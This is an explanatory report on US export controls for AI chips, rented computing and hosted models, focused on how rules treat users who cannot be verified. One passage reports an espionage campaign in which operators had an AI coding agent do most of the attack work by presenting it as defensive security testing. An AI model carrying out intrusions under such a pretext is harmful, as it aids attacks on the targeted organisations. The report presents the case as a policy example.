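# Restricting access to frontier AI when users and destinations cannot be verified

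## What is restricted, and what cannot be checked

An export control is a legal rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. BIS has applied them to the hardware used for advanced artificial intelligence since October 2022, chiefly against China. BIS says the purpose is to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. AI companies add their own restrictions, most visibly by refusing to serve users who appear to be in particular countries.

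All these restrictions depend on telling one customer from another. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses a chip, computing service or model, rather than whoever bought it or passed it on. The end use is what the end user does with it. Suppliers and regulators often cannot establish, with the time and money they are willing to spend, whether a given user, use or destination is dangerous. Such a user, use or destination is unverifiable. The term describes only what the checker can establish, so an unverifiable customer may be a weapons laboratory or a hospital.

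### Chips, rented computing, weights and hosted models

A government or company can restrict AI at four layers, and the supplier's view of the customer differs at each.

The lowest layer is the chip. Developers train and run large models on specialised processors, which US rules rate by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Regulators can check much about the chip itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs sales of certain chips to China, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The seller also knows the buyer's name, the delivery address and the quantity. After delivery, the seller knows little about what happens to the chip. The buyer can resell it, build it into a server, send it to another country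 or rent it out.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the engineering that such policies assume. Chip controls, he observes, presuppose three abilities that the controls themselves do not supply: verifying the end use and end user after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud or from a larger number of weaker chips. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported item to an unauthorised user, use or place.

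Remote access is the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. A control on shipments alone misses it because the customer uses the chips without receiving them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's newest rule is meant to close off remote access through data centres in third countries.

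A data centre operator sees more than a chip seller does. For billing and fraud detection, it already records how many chip-hours a customer uses, on which type of chip, how the chips are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they draw. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads a training run over several providers, each of which sees only part of it. Even when the software is right, the operator learns only that a customer is training a model, not what the model is for.

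The company that sold the chips to the data centre knows even less about who uses them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The strongest chips eligible for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule have just under 21,000 TPP each, so the threshold is equivalent to a little over 570 of them. A supplier can count the chips it ships, but whether one Chinese company uses that many depends on rental contracts to which the supplier is not a party.

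Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, stored in a file. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* distinguishes weights from other forms of access because whoever holds the file can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. A developer that licenses its weights to a named partner knows who received them. Anyone may download open weights and run them unsupervised. The developer may see that a download took place, but not the copies that follow or what people do with them.

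The last layer is use of a hosted model. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Of all the suppliers, the developer sees the most of what users do, because every request and answer passes through its machines and it can store them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable* (2026), for instance, mentions that the company keeps customer data for 30 days and uses it to find and shut down attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

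The provider of a chat service can see the text of a conversation but knows much less about the user. Users can falsify their location and obscure their identity, and both affect what the law allows. Just Security gives the example of one piece of technical information sent to three people. A Canadian in Canada may receive it without a licence. A South African in the United States may need one, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal altogether. The provider sees the same text in all three cases.

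This already matters for single answers. Testers at the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the separate US rules on defence articles, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that those rules would probably cover. The testers did not build any of the items to check whether the answers were right, so the exercise shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of its size. Just Security argues that the company which deploys a closed model should count as the exporter of such answers. Because civil liability for export violations is strict, the company could then be liable even if a user had deceived the model.

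### What is unknown, and why

Three facts can be missing: who the end user is, what the end use is, and where the item ends up. Some of these can be known without the others. BIS may know which Chinese cloud company received a batch of chips and which building they are in, but not what that company's customers do with them. The provider of a hosted model may read a request for missile guidance code, and so have a good idea of the end use, without knowing who sent it. A chip dealer may have honest answers about its first buyer but be unable to trace the chips after that buyer resells them.

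End use is probably the hardest of these to establish from outside, because so much legitimate work resembles the work that worries regulators. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large computing cluster, but Ansari points out that power data alone cannot show whether it is being used for AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari also notes that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

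A fact may be missing because someone hides it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the operators got the company's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic had the whole exchange on its own servers but at the outset lacked a true account of its purpose.

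A fact may also be missing because an honest party cannot prove it. For example, the owner of a data centre may want to show that its chips have never trained a model for an army. For now, it can offer a promise, some paperwork and perhaps a site visit, but its books record only payments and chip-hours. Some chips already contain counters that log the operations they perform. Ansari considers these weak evidence against a determined cheat, because they were designed for debugging and the chip's own control software can access them. A tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and a further four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

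A supplier may be unable to tell a liar from an honest party who lacks proof. The November 2026 rule similarly treats inability and refusal alike. A data centre that "cannot or will not" supply enough information about its customers, in the National Law Review's wording, raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Dishonesty and lack of proof still call for different remedies. Better instruments and recognised certificates would help the honest party a good deal, but investigators and penalties are likely to matter more against someone who forges certificates.

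### Why AI makes the checking harder

Dual use, meaning that one product serves both civil and military purposes, is an old problem in export control, and general-purpose AI is an extreme case of it. The same chips can train a translation system or a targeting system. With models, even a single request can have both legitimate and harmful uses. A security engineer who wants to repair a program and an intruder who wants to break into it may both begin by asking a model to find the flaws in the code. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the same properties, such as an ability to comprehend code, help both attackers and defenders. A supplier can sometimes infer the purpose from a long pattern of requests, but rarely from a single one.

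A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a data centre, a firm that rents out capacity, and then the people whose program runs on it. The law firm Katten stresses in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the November rule covers a direct customer that trains or provides models on behalf of a Chinese company. To comply, a supplier has to learn about its customer's customer. What it learns can also go out of date, because a data centre can install its chips for one tenant and later rent them to another, changing the end user and the end use without moving the hardware.

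Hosted models have resellers too. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it had to ask Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that also offered them, to revoke access for its own users, according to *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* in The Indian Express.

The provider of a hosted model sees an account, which may belong to one person or to a firm with employees of many nationalities, and may send requests with no person involved at the time. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the indirect routes to a model: API calls, internal company tools with a model built in, and autonomous agents that forward prompts or code. A provider that checked the passport of everyone who signed up would still not know whose question a customer's software was relaying. According to Woodward and Rogoyski,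 Anthropic switched the models off for everyone in June because it could not quickly separate foreign nationals, the only people the government's order concerned, from its domestic users.

### Evasion and displacement

A restriction can fail to reduce danger in two easily confused ways. One is evasion, which means getting the restricted item or service itself despite the restriction. Within a year of the first chip controls, BIS observed Chinese entities using third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

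Displacement means that the restriction works as written but the risky activity shifts to another place, supplier, product or method. For example, a hacking group that loses its account with an American provider might download an open-weights model and carry on from its own machines. The group has not evaded the restriction, since it is still shut out of the provider's service, but the provider can no longer monitor what it does.

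Some conduct could be either evasion or displacement. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one computing provider can split its work among several providers or jurisdictions. This is evasion if the customer obtains the same restricted computing power in pieces too small to attract notice, and displacement if it moves to a foreign supplier whose chips the restriction never covered. The distinction matters because tighter checks should reduce evasion, other things being equal, but may well increase displacement. A user who can no longer get the original has more reason to look for a substitute chip, service or model that does the job well enough. Customs seizures and prosecutions are also evidence only about evasion, so a count of them could fall to zero while the activity continued elsewhere.

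### The main US steps

- October 2022: BIS releases broad controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, aimed mainly at China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) takes as its starting point.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to chips with lower performance and to more countries, as Mondaq reports.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips with new controls on some model weights; in May it announces that it will not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
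- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200.
- June 2026: the US government orders Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- November 2026: BIS brings remote access through data centres anywhere in the world under licence and, as Morrison Foerster notes, formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

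The controls have widened overall, but not steadily. BIS abandoned one framework before enforcing it, and relaxed its policy on one class of chips ten months before tightening the rules on renting them.

### What people disagree about

Almost everyone agrees that suppliers lack much of the information these rules require, but people disagree about what follows from that. The disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is how much gets through. If smugglers and shell companies obtain most of what they want, a restriction mainly burdens customers who obey it, but if they obtain only a tenth, it may still be very useful. The second is what users do when a restriction keeps them out. They might give up, use something weaker, or find an equally good product from a supplier who watches them less closely. The third is who is harmed. It could be the restricted country, a third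 country that hosts the diverted trade, or the country that imposed the restriction, whose own companies may lose customers and whose allies may lose a tool for defending their networks while attackers find another one.

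## How export control rules treat a party they cannot verify

US export control law has no general rule for buyers who cannot be verified. Officials have instead added separate measures over the years. Some let a sale go ahead unless something looks wrong, while others block it until someone provides the missing information. The remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 moved foreign data centres a long way from the first approach towards the second, but it reuses the older measures and is hard to understand without them.

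### What a seller has to know

Many of the EAR's requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that this includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. The EAR's definition lets BIS infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A dealer who strongly suspects that a buyer is a front for a Chinese laboratory, and decides not to ask, may well have knowledge in the legal sense.

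BIS's know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR, sets out a procedure for applying this definition. The seller looks for red flags, or signs that the goods may go to the wrong place or use. A customer might be reluctant to say what the goods are for, order equipment that does not fit its business, refuse the installation and training that such buyers normally want, or give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. If the seller sees no red flag, it can generally accept what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If it sees one, it must inquire, and if the answers do not resolve the doubt, it should either drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. The guidance also bars self-blinding, such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from volunteering information about end use.

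This procedure is fairly generous to an unverifiable buyer with tidy paperwork, because it treats the absence of red flags as a sign that nothing is wrong. BIS has tightened it mainly by adding red flags. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency announced that supplying advanced chips to a computing provider that trains AI models for a company headquartered in China raises a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence uses. Guidance that month also advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

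The European Union has a similar clause for goods that are not on any control list. Article 4 of its Dual-Use Regulation requires an authorisation when a national authority has told the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who is aware of such a use but has not heard from the authority must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend the requirement to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion, so an exporter with a doubtful customer may have a duty in some member states but not in others.

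### Statements and inspections

An end-use statement is a signed document in which the buyer declares who will use an item and for what. Governments sometimes add their own assurance. For example, the EAR requires a statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce for many licensed exports to China above a set value. If the buyer lied, prosecutors can use the false statement against them, but a buyer determined to lie can write the same things as an honest one.

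An end-use check is an inspection by US officials, either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have arrived. The officials check whether the company exists, whether it has the goods and whether its account of their use is plausible. These inspections work best for something like a machine tool, which stays in one place and does much the same job every day. An inspector at a data centre can count the chips and read the serial numbers, but can learn about remote users only from the operator's records.

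The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company with facilities in Malaysia, gives some idea of how an on-site check fits into a longer inquiry. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports a timeline from the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. By June 2025 Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list. The authorities launched a criminal investigation that year, after an on-site check and an interview with Megaspeed's then chief executive. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful. Because the government was already suspicious when it sent inspectors, the case is evidence that visits can help to test a lead, but it provides little evidence of how often they would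 find an unsuspected problem.

### The Unverified List

Sometimes BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. The company may have moved, or its government may refuse to let inspectors in. Under section 744.15 of the EAR, BIS can then put the company on the Unverified List, even if it does not believe the company has done anything wrong. Sellers can still ship to a listed company, but not under licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let them ship without an individual licence. For goods that need no licence, the seller must first get a signed statement from the company about the end use, including a promise to cooperate with checks.

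The Entity List is much harsher. Companies on it need a licence for whatever items BIS specifies, often everything under the EAR, and BIS frequently reviews applications with a presumption of denial. To list a company, the government normally needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to think the company is acting, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests.

On 7 October 2022, the day BIS released its first controls on AI chips, Matthew Axelrod, then the agency's assistant secretary for export enforcement, issued a memorandum that connected the two lists. Under the memorandum, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A rule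 issued the same day made a government's sustained failure to allow checks a possible ground for an Entity List designation. A company that is willing to receive inspectors can therefore get the treatment BIS otherwise gives to suspected wrongdoers, because of what its government did.

The policy seems to have had some effect in China. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day of the memorandum. Checks then resumed with the Ministry of Commerce's cooperation, and in December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese parties whose legitimacy it had confirmed. It removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia allowed no comparable access, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List. A deadline probably works on a government that still has much trade to lose. The evidence for this is imperfect, because diplomacy may have influenced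 the timing of the August 2023 removals, which came a few days before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. A successful visit also does not establish what a company does in the following years.

Japan's first response to the same kind of doubt is stricter than that of the United States, which starts by requiring a signed statement. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry publishes a Foreign End User List of organisations whose involvement with weapons of mass destruction it cannot rule out. An exporter dealing with one of them must apply for a licence unless it is clear that the goods will not be used for such weapons.

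### Countries, headquarters and owners

Under licensing by destination, the regulator requires a licence for a whole country without first deciding which buyers are dangerous. The seller needs to know only where the goods are going. Every buyer in the country initially gets the same treatment, so honest buyers face the same restrictions as dangerous ones because the regulator cannot tell them apart. The licence applicant has to supply the facts, and where BIS applies a presumption of denial, it will usually refuse an application that is missing one.

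The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended this method worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips under a licence exception. BIS would presume approval for many other countries up to a national cap, and would presume denial for the most sensitive ones. A single buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, without a licence.

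The caps would have dealt with unverifiable users by limiting the total number of chips that buyers in a country could pass on, so BIS would not have had to know which buyers were doing so. They would also have restricted legitimate buyers in countries where legitimate demand exceeded the allowance. BIS abandoned the rule without enforcing it. According to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*, BIS has since explained that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

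In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of exports to China for chips up to the H200 class. Besides the laboratory tests, the rule limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must show that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This last condition leaves much of the checking to a company in China, where US officials find it hardest to verify anything.

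A company can get around any rule based on destination by opening a subsidiary somewhere else. Since November 2023, BIS has therefore also required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company itself is located. Mondaq reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, after exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. Exporters can check where a buyer is headquartered more easily than what it intends to do with the chips, but the ultimate parent can still be hard to identify behind a chain of holding companies. The headquarters rule also does not apply to a Malaysian firm with Malaysian owners, even if it resells chips to China.

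Before the affiliates rule, a subsidiary that was legally distinct from a company on the Entity List was not itself subject to the list's restrictions. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) describes how the rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extended them to any company that listed parties own 50 per cent or more of, directly or indirectly. The rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so it covers a company in which three of them own 20 per cent each. Under BIS's Red Flag 29, an exporter that cannot determine who owns a customer must either resolve the question or apply for a licence.

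BIS stayed this rule soon after it took effect, from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). The stay was due to expire ten days before the remote access rule took effect, so the 50 per cent test applies again unless BIS has renewed the stay.

### Preapproval, letters and deemed exports

BIS can also check a company before anyone places an order. Under its validated end-user programme, it examines the company once and then lets suppliers ship stated items to it without individual licences. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a version for data centres, meant to make exports to them quick and reliable. The Diffusion Rule split this version in two, one for companies from the United States and certain allied countries that build around the world, and one for companies that build in particular places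 up to a particular size. Companies in the first group had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

According to National Law Review, the November rule abolished validated status for data centres, though the general programme remains. An honest foreign operator has lost the formal route BIS had designed for showing its honesty in advance. This is a little odd, because the same rule penalises operators that cannot provide information.

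BIS still uses preapproval in chip manufacturing. A factory may not know what a customer's chip is for, so BIS makes it presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. One way to overcome this presumption is to show that BIS has approved or authorised the designer. The November rule removed some of the other ways, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as "authorized", face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

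When BIS has information that a seller lacks, or does not want to wait for a new regulation, it can send an is-informed letter requiring a named company to get a licence for stated exports from then on. The recipient's ignorance no longer matters, because the letter itself supplies the knowledge. BIS need not disclose its evidence, and the letter does not bind competitors who haven't received one. In April 2025 the government used such a notice to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also came as a letter to one company.

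For deemed exports, the law uses nationality as a stand-in for risk, based on the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and one with US permanent residence falls outside the rule. An employer can check these facts from documents, at least for its own staff, but they are only a rough guide to what a person will do with the technology.

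### The remote access rule of November 2026

As Chinese companies turned to renting chips abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to be regularly cited among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. BIS's own advice had helped leave such rentals unrestricted. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR.

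Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence when the total capacity that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can use exceeds 12 million TPP, regardless of the size of the shipment. The total includes capacity across linked data centres that work as a single pool, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

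Note 3 to this section makes the largest change for unverifiable customers. A supplier who wants to show that it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether any customer is under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The older guidance obliged a seller to ask questions when it saw a red flag. Under Note 3, missing answers raise a red flag themselves, and the supplier is presumed to know of the forbidden use until it resolves that red flag, according to National Law Review.

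The control continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to provide computing above the threshold to covered companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs authorisation even if it had no part in the original import. Suppliers must warn their customers of this. The main exclusion is for systems that only rank or recommend products, services or content, such as those used by online shops, and anyone relying on it must file with BIS. National Law Review also notes that the rule as written does not cover a Chinese company that rents from an American site, because the chips have not left the United States.

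Data centres that already served covered companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS neither defines "significant" nor identifies the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The sanction is also vague. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be relying on most data centres wanting more chips.

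The rule also adds licence requirements for countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The table is based on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), with details from National Law Review and Holland & Knight.

| Destination of the chips | Licence required for the destination | BIS's review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Yes | Case by case for certain lower-performance chips to China and Macau, otherwise presumption of denial |
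| Groups D:1 and D:4 (countries of national security or missile concern) | Yes, except for countries also in the favoured groups A:5 and A:6 | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for transactions among preapproved entities | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |

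For the last group, BIS considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. A supplier that uses the exclusion for American recipients must report every transaction monthly, listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, the quantities and the TPP. BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export control status among the possible consequences.

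The position of the UAE is less clear than the others. In July 2026 the United States gave it A:5 status, a first for an Arab nation according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the change made it possible for the Emirati government to receive AI chips without a licence. Holland & Knight present the licence requirement as new in November, whereas A&O Shearman tie it to the July rule. On either reading, a buyer in the UAE, especially one with preapproval, is considerably better placed than a buyer in Malaysia.

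### A Malaysian data centre with one unknown customer

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review uses 15,832 for the H100, so it takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. With Nvidia's newer B300, it takes only 223 chips. A threshold fixed in TPP will cover smaller installations as chips improve.

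Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H100s from an American server maker for a new data centre. It plans to rent 200 to a local bank and 800 to a software firm registered in Singapore. The software firm belongs to a holding company that will not name its owners.

The seller needs a licence in any case, because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer has no American parent. BIS will review the application case by case. If an American company owned the data centre, this requirement would not apply. The seller would file a monthly report instead, and whether the sale could go ahead would depend entirely on the end-use control.

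Under that control, the seller has to ask who the customers are. The software firm's 800 chips come to about 12.7 million TPP, so if a Chinese company owns the firm, the data centre is over the threshold. The data centre does not know who owns the firm and cannot tell the seller, so the seller is presumed to know that the chips will serve a covered company. Until someone identifies the owner, the legal result is the same whether it is a Bangkok family that avoids publicity or a supplier of the Chinese army.

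The holding company could disclose its owners, or the data centre could drop the customer or rent it only 700 chips, about 11.1 million TPP. At that size, the centre would stay below the threshold even if the customer turned out to be a covered company, provided no other covered company used the centre or a linked site. The customer's ownership should then no longer matter, though BIS has yet to show whether it reads Note 3 this way. Or the seller could apply for a licence under the end-use control too, leaving BIS to address the ownership question that the data centre could not answer. If the seller ships and a Chinese company later buys the software firm, the data centre's operator would appear to need authorisation to continue.

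A second test also applies. BIS says an older control, section 744.23, already covers chips for a data centre where a company from a D:5 country uses more than 50 per cent of the total computing. The software firm would use 80 per cent. This test has no minimum size, so a centre with 100 chips that rents 60 to a Chinese company could fall under it, even though the centre is below a tenth of the 12 million threshold. Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

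### Whether BIS has the authority

Lawyers disagree about how much of this BIS may do without a new statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a chip's computing power does not move an item to the customer, and BIS based its earlier advice on this reasoning. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 statute to cloud services, apparently because the agency believed it needed the change. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

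The argument for the rule is that it still controls hardware. End-use conditions on exported goods are an old practice, and the EAR already defines an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. The argument seems fairly strong for a shipment that has not yet left, where the supplier knows what the data centre plans to do. It is weaker for a foreign operator that lawfully imported its chips two years ago and has now signed a new tenant, because the only change is a service between two foreign companies.

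BIS's claim about the past is probably the hardest to defend. The agency now maintains that section 744.23 has covered primary remote users since 2023, because it applies to exports "for an entity" with headquarters in a D:5 country, and advises companies that violated it to disclose this voluntarily. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly extend those words to computing delivered as a service, and Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice has a reasonable complaint, but it may have trouble getting a court to hear it. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control functions from most ordinary judicial review of agency action, and the claim may not be tested in court until BIS penalises someone.

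In its announcement, BIS describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual origin as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### How much BIS can check

When an exporter cannot verify a party and applies for a licence, BIS may be no better able to verify it. In the mid-2020s the agency carried out about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, across all controlled items, and had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer's territory includes four of the five countries newly subject to licensing, and National Law Review names the same four among the largest importers of AI chips. These figures predate the November rule, which brings new applications from the region, requests from existing data centres within 90 days and perhaps many voluntary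 disclosures.

The monthly reports should help BIS decide where to look. The first are due on 1 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). But the reports cover only recipients with American headquarters or parent companies, which BIS trusted enough to exclude from the licence requirement. For everyone else, the agency depends on what applicants submit.

In practice, private companies do most of the checking. The data centre screens its tenants, the chip supplier collects the results, and BIS reviews them if it requests them. Technical checks on the chips themselves might eventually give BIS firmer evidence. Banks may also run checks, because a refused or delayed licence can leave a data centre without the income to pay its debts. Dechert advises lenders to examine tenants and ownership before lending, and to include in the loan agreement a right to information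 when customers, owners or end uses change.

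## The case for refusing access when risk cannot be checked

When neither the seller nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can find out who a customer is or what it will do, the simplest response is to turn the customer away. BIS came close to this position in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule on AI chips. It argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses. Controls that applied only when a seller knew of such a use had therefore become less effective. The rule required Americans to obtain a licence before supporting the production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not determine the precise end use. It also set a presumption of denial for most applications to export AI chips there.

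Members of Congress who support chip controls often make a military case for them. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill from its chairman, Brian Mast. The bill would require a licence for chips above one level of computing power and ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), Mast said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games, but that the issue was the future of warfare.

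Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, has become these supporters' main example. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about a press report of near-empty Megaspeed offices and of a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), two senators put the company's purchases of Nvidia chips since June 2024 at more than $4.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action* reports the Treasury secretary as saying that four departments and agencies, including his own and the Pentagon, had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but Commerce had not. Nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended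 up in China. His defence, as Gioino (2026) describes it in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, is that Nvidia did not know, which supporters of refusal would see as a reason not to ship.

Few people want refusal without exceptions. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, are among the strongest advocates of enforcement. Yet CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed licences with a presumption of approval for large exports to third countries, provided the exporter screens the customer. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) suggested requiring chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Supporters of refusal mostly agree that customers should be denied access by default when the facts about them are missing.

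### The refusal threshold

Suppose a supplier faces a group of customers it cannot tell apart. Let p be the chance that any one of them is malicious, L the loss from serving a malicious customer, and B the benefit from serving an honest one. The average value of serving a customer is (1 − p)B − pL. This is negative, so the supplier should refuse, when

p > B/(B + L).

If L is a thousand times B, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The supplier would be right to turn away almost a thousand honest customers to stop one malicious one. This is why supporters of refusal are not persuaded by the point that most customers are honest. By the same reasoning, the agencies that wanted to blacklist Megaspeed did not need to be confident that it was smuggling.

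*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) develops a similar test for AI restrictions in general, which multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, or pL/((1 − p)B) in the notation above. The targetedness ratio is the proportion of harm that a restriction prevents divided by the proportion of legitimate value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm. A complete refusal that works perfectly removes all the harm and all the legitimate value, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the test reduces to the threshold above.

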